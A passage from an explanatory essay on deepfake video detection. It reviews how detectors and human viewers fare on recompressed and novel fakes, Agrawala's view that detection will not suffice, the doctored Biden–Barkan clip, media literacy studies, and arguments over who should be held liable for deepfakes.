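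*LADDER* (2026), which tracks only the vertical movement of points on the lips, offers one reason. In one test set, three of the five generators moved the mouth more than real speakers do, but another, IP-LAP, moved it less. Researchers often assume that fake mouths move too much, but a detector that has learned to treat large movements as a sign of a fake would be especially likely to classify IP-LAP's videos as real.

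Some cues may work better across different generators. The detector in *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) looks for lip movements that don't fit the movements of the head, and averaged an AUC of 97.4% on ten generators covered by its training. This cue seems well suited to detecting fakes made with the 2019 editing system, which takes the head from one moment of the recording and the mouth from another. That system was not among the ten, however.

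### Fakes from real circulation

Fakes that people encounter have usually passed through several apps, and detectors are not given the name of the program that made them. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains fakes that circulated on social media during 2024. Miyachi and Uys (2026) report in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that the leading open-source detectors had 45–50% lower AUC on it than on academic test sets, and that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

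Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells a detector, and their remedy is to retrain it constantly on fakes from new generators. The detector scored an AUC of 0.822 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, against 0.79 for the best commercial rival and 0.63 for the best open-source model. But when they set it to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. BitMind has reason to present its product well, so this unflattering 24% figure is probably the most credible in the paper.

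Detectors score even lower in tests on wholly AI-generated scenes. These tests are less relevant to detecting a changed word in an interview, but they show how detectors perform on unfamiliar generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tests seven detectors on nine sources of generated video. In 26 of the 63 pairings the AUC was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to rate real videos as more likely to be fake than the generated ones.

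In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real, generated and partly altered videos, compressed to imitate social media apps. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. They also measured two causes of this poor performance separately. New generators and subjects cut one detector's AUC from 0.74 to 0.63 without any recompression. Recompression alone cut another's from 0.93 to about 0.5, which is chance level, within five rounds.

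People did no better. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of the clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists, who were right 54.7% of the time, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The specialists had no advantage over the students. But these viewers only watched the clips, while the analyst in 2020 compared still frames with a reference image. That slow check is still worth making when the suspect words in a disputed interview include an M, B or P.

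## Agrawala's case that detection will not be enough

In October 2020, a few months after the detector paper appeared, Agrawala told Stanford HAI that the paper's approach had a limited future. As tools for manipulating video improve, he said, "the capability of technology to detect manipulation will get worse and worse." He also distinguished detecting manipulation from detecting disinformation, which he said is "much, much harder". He therefore wanted more media literacy and "systems of accountability", which could include laws against deliberately producing disinformation, penalties for breaking them, and "mechanisms to repair the harms caused as a result".

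According to the same article, Agrawala warns that there is no long-term technical solution to deepfakes. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is broader than the quotations, which are about detection. Technical approaches also include provenance records such as Content Credentials, which don't depend on finding traces of a forgery.

He made the forecast more strongly in his undated interview with Analytics India Magazine. In the long run, he said, "I do not believe that detection tools will work in any reasonable way." He expected fakes to become impossible to distinguish from originals.

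Much of what he said in these years was about the benefits of the tools. In a February 2021 talk, "Making and Breaking Video", at a Stanford Social Innovation Review conference, he said his group had thought about how deepfakes could affect society and "were worried", but that the tools were for creating stories and the problem was misuse. On a podcast that May, he chose to focus on benefits such as sparing film crews costly reshoots and helping people with damaged vocal cords regain their natural voices, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *How AI is Changing Video Editing* (2021), which paraphrases him throughout.

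He described the medical project to Analytics India Magazine. After surgery to remove the larynx, many people speak with an electrolarynx, a vibrating device held against the throat that makes the voice sound robotic. His group planned to record patients before surgery and use the recordings to convert the robotic speech back into their own voices.

By July 2024, Agrawala's emphasis had shifted towards how people use the technology. In Stanford Report's *Using AI tools to tell stories*, he called deepfakes "a human problem more than a technical problem" and said that users "will have to take responsibility for the images they produce". He now treated detection as one of several strategies and said it was "not going to be foolproof", but he did not repeat the forecast that it would fail. He added red-teaming, in which developers try to get harmful output from their own system so that they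 can block it. He still listed literacy and legislation but did not mention repairing harm. Storytelling was still his main reason for building the tools, as it had been in the joint ethics statement of 2019.

### Manipulated is not the same as misleading

The Stanford HAI article illustrates the argument with a doctored interview of Joe Biden. At the end of August 2020, Steve Scalise, then the second-ranking House Republican, tweeted a clip of Biden talking with Ady Barkan, an activist who had lost his speech to ALS and spoke through a computerized voice. The clip gave the false impression that Biden supported defunding the police, CBS News reported in *Twitter flags video shared by top House Republican*.

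In the original interview, Biden said that the reforms he proposed were not the same as defunding the police. Barkan then asked whether they could agree to "redirect some of the funding", and Biden answered, "Yes, absolutely." Whoever edited the clip added just two words, "for police", to the end of the question. The words came from earlier in the interview, according to The Hill's *Scalise on altered Biden video*, and were in the same computerized voice.

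Barkan recognized that his question had been altered. "These are not my words," he wrote on Twitter, according to The Hill's *Pelosi, Biden slam Scalise for doctored video that altered activist's words*. Twitter flagged the clip as manipulated. Scalise conceded that "it shouldn't have been edited" and said he would remove that portion.

The 2020 detector would not have helped here. "Police" begins with a P, one of the three sounds it checks, but Barkan's mouth did not move when his computer spoke, as The Daily Moth's *Rep. Scalise posts manipulated video clip of disabled man's interview with Biden* also reports. His lips did not match the sound even in the genuine parts of the interview. A program that looks for joins in audio might have found the splice, so the case doesn't prove that all detection would have failed. It does show that a witness who has an audience and an untouched recording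 can expose a fake without a detector.

Scalise's defence bears more directly on Agrawala's argument. He argued that Biden had twice said yes to redirecting money away from the police, so the clip was fair to Biden's position. By then nobody disputed that the clip had been edited, but the two sides still disagreed about whether it was misleading, and even a perfect detector could not have settled that.

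According to Stanford HAI, Agrawala also believes that most disinformation distorts the meaning of things people really said. The evidence broadly supports this view. Weikmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, cite research suggesting that most visual disinformation in public circulation does not need sophisticated manipulation. That may be changing. Myers and Thompson (2025), in *A.I. Videos Have Flooded Social Media*, reported that deceptive videos surged on the main platforms in the two months after OpenAI released Sora, an app that makes video from written prompts.

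Much altered video, however, deceives nobody. Agrawala said in 2024 that most of the video people watch is altered, in the sense that somebody has edited and carefully designed it. Labelling content as manipulated can imply that it is deceptive when it isn't, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Even a flawless detector would flag an instruction video reworded for a new audience and pass a real quotation with its context cut off.

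This part of his case therefore holds no matter how good detectors become. They are still useful, because sometimes the whole lie is that a person said certain words, and proof that the video was edited refutes it.

### Will fakes stop leaving traces?

The forecast that detection will get worse rests on a simple idea: a detector can only use differences between real and fake video. Suppose it sees equal numbers of each. The best accuracy that any detector can reach is

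$$A_{\max} = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

where *D* measures how much the two kinds of video differ statistically, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). If *D* is 0.1, even an ideal detector is right only 55% of the time. As synthesis improves *D* should shrink, and no amount of ingenuity on the detector's side can get around that limit.

Existing detectors have done badly on recompressed video and on video from new generators, much as Agrawala expected. But a low score doesn't show that fakes lack detectable traces, because a detector can miss traces that are there. Retraining on a new generator's output often recovers some of the loss, which would be impossible if the traces were gone. The record therefore supports the claim that detectors keep falling behind, but not yet his stronger claim that fakes will become impossible to detect.

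Human viewers are not reliable detectors either. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, reviewers who had all gone through the same training made 53,550 judgments and were right about 60.3% of the time on generated videos and 71.9% on real ones. *Is this real?* found that an algorithm did better than people on still images. People did better on deepfake video, but only against a weak algorithm.

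Hany Farid, a co-author of the 2020 detector, has come close to Agrawala's view. In July 2026 he said deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). His company, GetReal, sells detection, so he had little to gain by admitting this.

Farid does expect detection to work sooner on live video calls. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he explains that an impostor on a call has to generate the fake in real time, while detection software can wait five seconds and examine hundreds of frames. Someone making a file can spend all day perfecting it. The forecast is therefore most worrying for finished recordings, which are what transcript-based editors produce.

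### Does media literacy training work?

Agrawala does not say in these interviews what media literacy should consist of. Most researchers have tested the obvious version, teaching people to spot fakes. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that untrained people often perform close to chance at this and tend to be overconfident.

The largest of the experiments on video, *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025), tested 1,361 people in Switzerland on ten-second clips. The half who first saw brief tips on recognizing deepfakes did no better overall than the rest, although the effect of the tips varied with people's earlier experience of deepfakes and their media literacy. A Swiss report, *Deepfakes* (2024), adds that the tips did not make people unduly suspicious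 of real videos.

Two smaller experiments were more encouraging. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, 297 people watched either a control video or one that warned them about deepfakes and analyzed weakened examples, then judged ten videos. The warned group scored 0.625 standard deviations higher at recognizing deepfakes, which would put its average member ahead of roughly 73% of the control group. However, the reported 95% confidence interval is 0.61 to 1.32. An estimate should not be so close to the edge of its interval, so at least one of these figures may be wrong.

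The other, *Investigating the effects of an educational infographic and cognitive load*, tested 229 people on 12 political videos. Those who saw an infographic were more accurate and had a better idea of how they compared with others. The worst performers overestimated their standing the most.

The results probably conflict partly because the fakes differed in quality. Vogler and colleagues deliberately used high-quality deepfakes, which have fewer flaws for trained viewers to spot. Differences in the lessons may also have contributed, since a video that dissects examples is more engaging than a short list of tips.

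Results for still images are better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans, including written tips, illustrated tips, a game, and practice with feedback. The lessons improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 intelligence analysts received half an hour of training, and their accuracy rose by 9 points. Most of this came from a 14.2-point gain on real images, which the analysts had become less likely to mistake for fakes.

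Agrawala's own forecast implies a deeper problem with training people to spot flaws by eye, which is itself a form of detection. If better synthesis defeats software that looks for flaws, it will defeat people who look for them too, probably sooner.

Lasting media literacy would have to rely on something other than the picture. A viewer can look for the full interview, find out who posted the clip first, or ask the supposed speaker. These checks don't depend on how good the fake is, but they take time. Geissler and colleagues note that even a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, is demanding and has to be repeated for every suspicious image.

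### Knowing that a video is fake may not be enough

Even viewers who recognize a fake can be influenced by it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants saw a deepfake of a politician making an extreme statement. The American version showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had previously supported those politicians.

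Media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, after three rounds of questions, but even short-lived damage could matter just before an election. The statements were also very out of character, and actors had imitated the voices, so a subtler edit might well be more convincing and do longer-lasting damage.

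Criminal accusations raise a similar problem. In experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, deepfake videos influenced viewers' judgments of whether a man was guilty of a crime, despite explicit warnings. In a follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, giving viewers further reasons to doubt the supposed witness did not make the warnings more effective.

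These findings strengthen the case for repairing the harm, a remedy that Agrawala mentioned in 2020 but not in 2024. If a correction changes what people believe about the video but not how they feel about its target, the target needs something more, perhaps damages or a prominent apology. Barkan asked for an apology as well as the removal of the clip. He also had a public following and the attention of national newspapers, which most victims of a false quotation lack.

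Deliberate deception is hard to punish because it is hard to prove that it was deliberate. Scalise admitted that the clip should not have been edited but still defended its message. A law against intentional disinformation would have to deal with answers like his, and a broad law could apply to satire or honest mistakes.

### Who should answer for a deepfake?

Agrawala said of deepfakes in 2024, "It's about lying." People can use the technology to lie or for positive purposes, and he held them responsible for how they use it. It's hard to disagree that a person who fakes a quotation to hurt someone is to blame, but that leaves open who else is to blame and which rules would prevent the most harm.

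The surge that Myers and Thompson reported after Sora's release is a good reason to look beyond users. People got a tool that made convincing deception quick and easy, along with platforms that would spread the results, but they did not become much more dishonest in two months. Design choices by toolmakers and platforms affect how many lies people tell with video, even if each lie also has a human author.

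Agrawala has acted as though he accepts this. His group withheld its editing code, and in 2024 he said it was always thinking about how its tools might be misused. Red-teaming is also a job for developers, since ordinary users can't remove a harmful capability from someone else's system. His precautions fit a view of shared responsibility better than they fit his remark that "it's really not about the tools".

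Farid expressed the shared view when he told Scientific American that there is "blame up and down the stack", from the person at the keyboard to the product, the companies that host it and the social media companies that spread the results. He would start with liability, letting victims sue a company that knew or should have known its product would do harm. Fried, Agrawala and their co-authors predicted in print that people would misuse their system for slander, so a company selling such an editor could hardly claim ignorance. It would have to defend itself by pointing to safeguards, such as a consent check, which would give it a financial reason to build them.

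Farid wants action against the businesses that make sexual deepfakes profitable. He names a couple of dozen hosting companies, the Apple and Google app stores, and payment firms such as Visa and PayPal. He thinks removing individual images can't keep up because someone can make a hundred more in 30 seconds. He helped with early versions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act but now calls it "a terrible law". He objects that it doesn't hold the makers of "nudify" apps accountable, has no penalties for false reports, and allows 48 hours for removal, which he considers far too slow for the internet.

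Farid and Agrawala agree on a good deal. In *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media*, Farid (2025) calls for "reasonable and proportional interventions" that would still allow creative uses, which is close to what Agrawala has wanted since 2019. Both want legal consequences, and both value public awareness but don't expect it to be enough. Farid says awareness doesn't solve the problem but reduces its impact. As a precaution, he and his wife have a safe word in case one of them gets an alarming call in the other's voice.

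They differ mostly in emphasis, and the right emphasis depends on the fake. An app built to undress people in photographs has a developer, a host and a payment processor, and pressure on any of them could prevent thousands of images. The Biden clip needed only a simple splice that any audio editor can make. Blocking the tool would have been neither possible nor sensible, and the people who could be held responsible for the clip were whoever cut it and the congressman who posted it.
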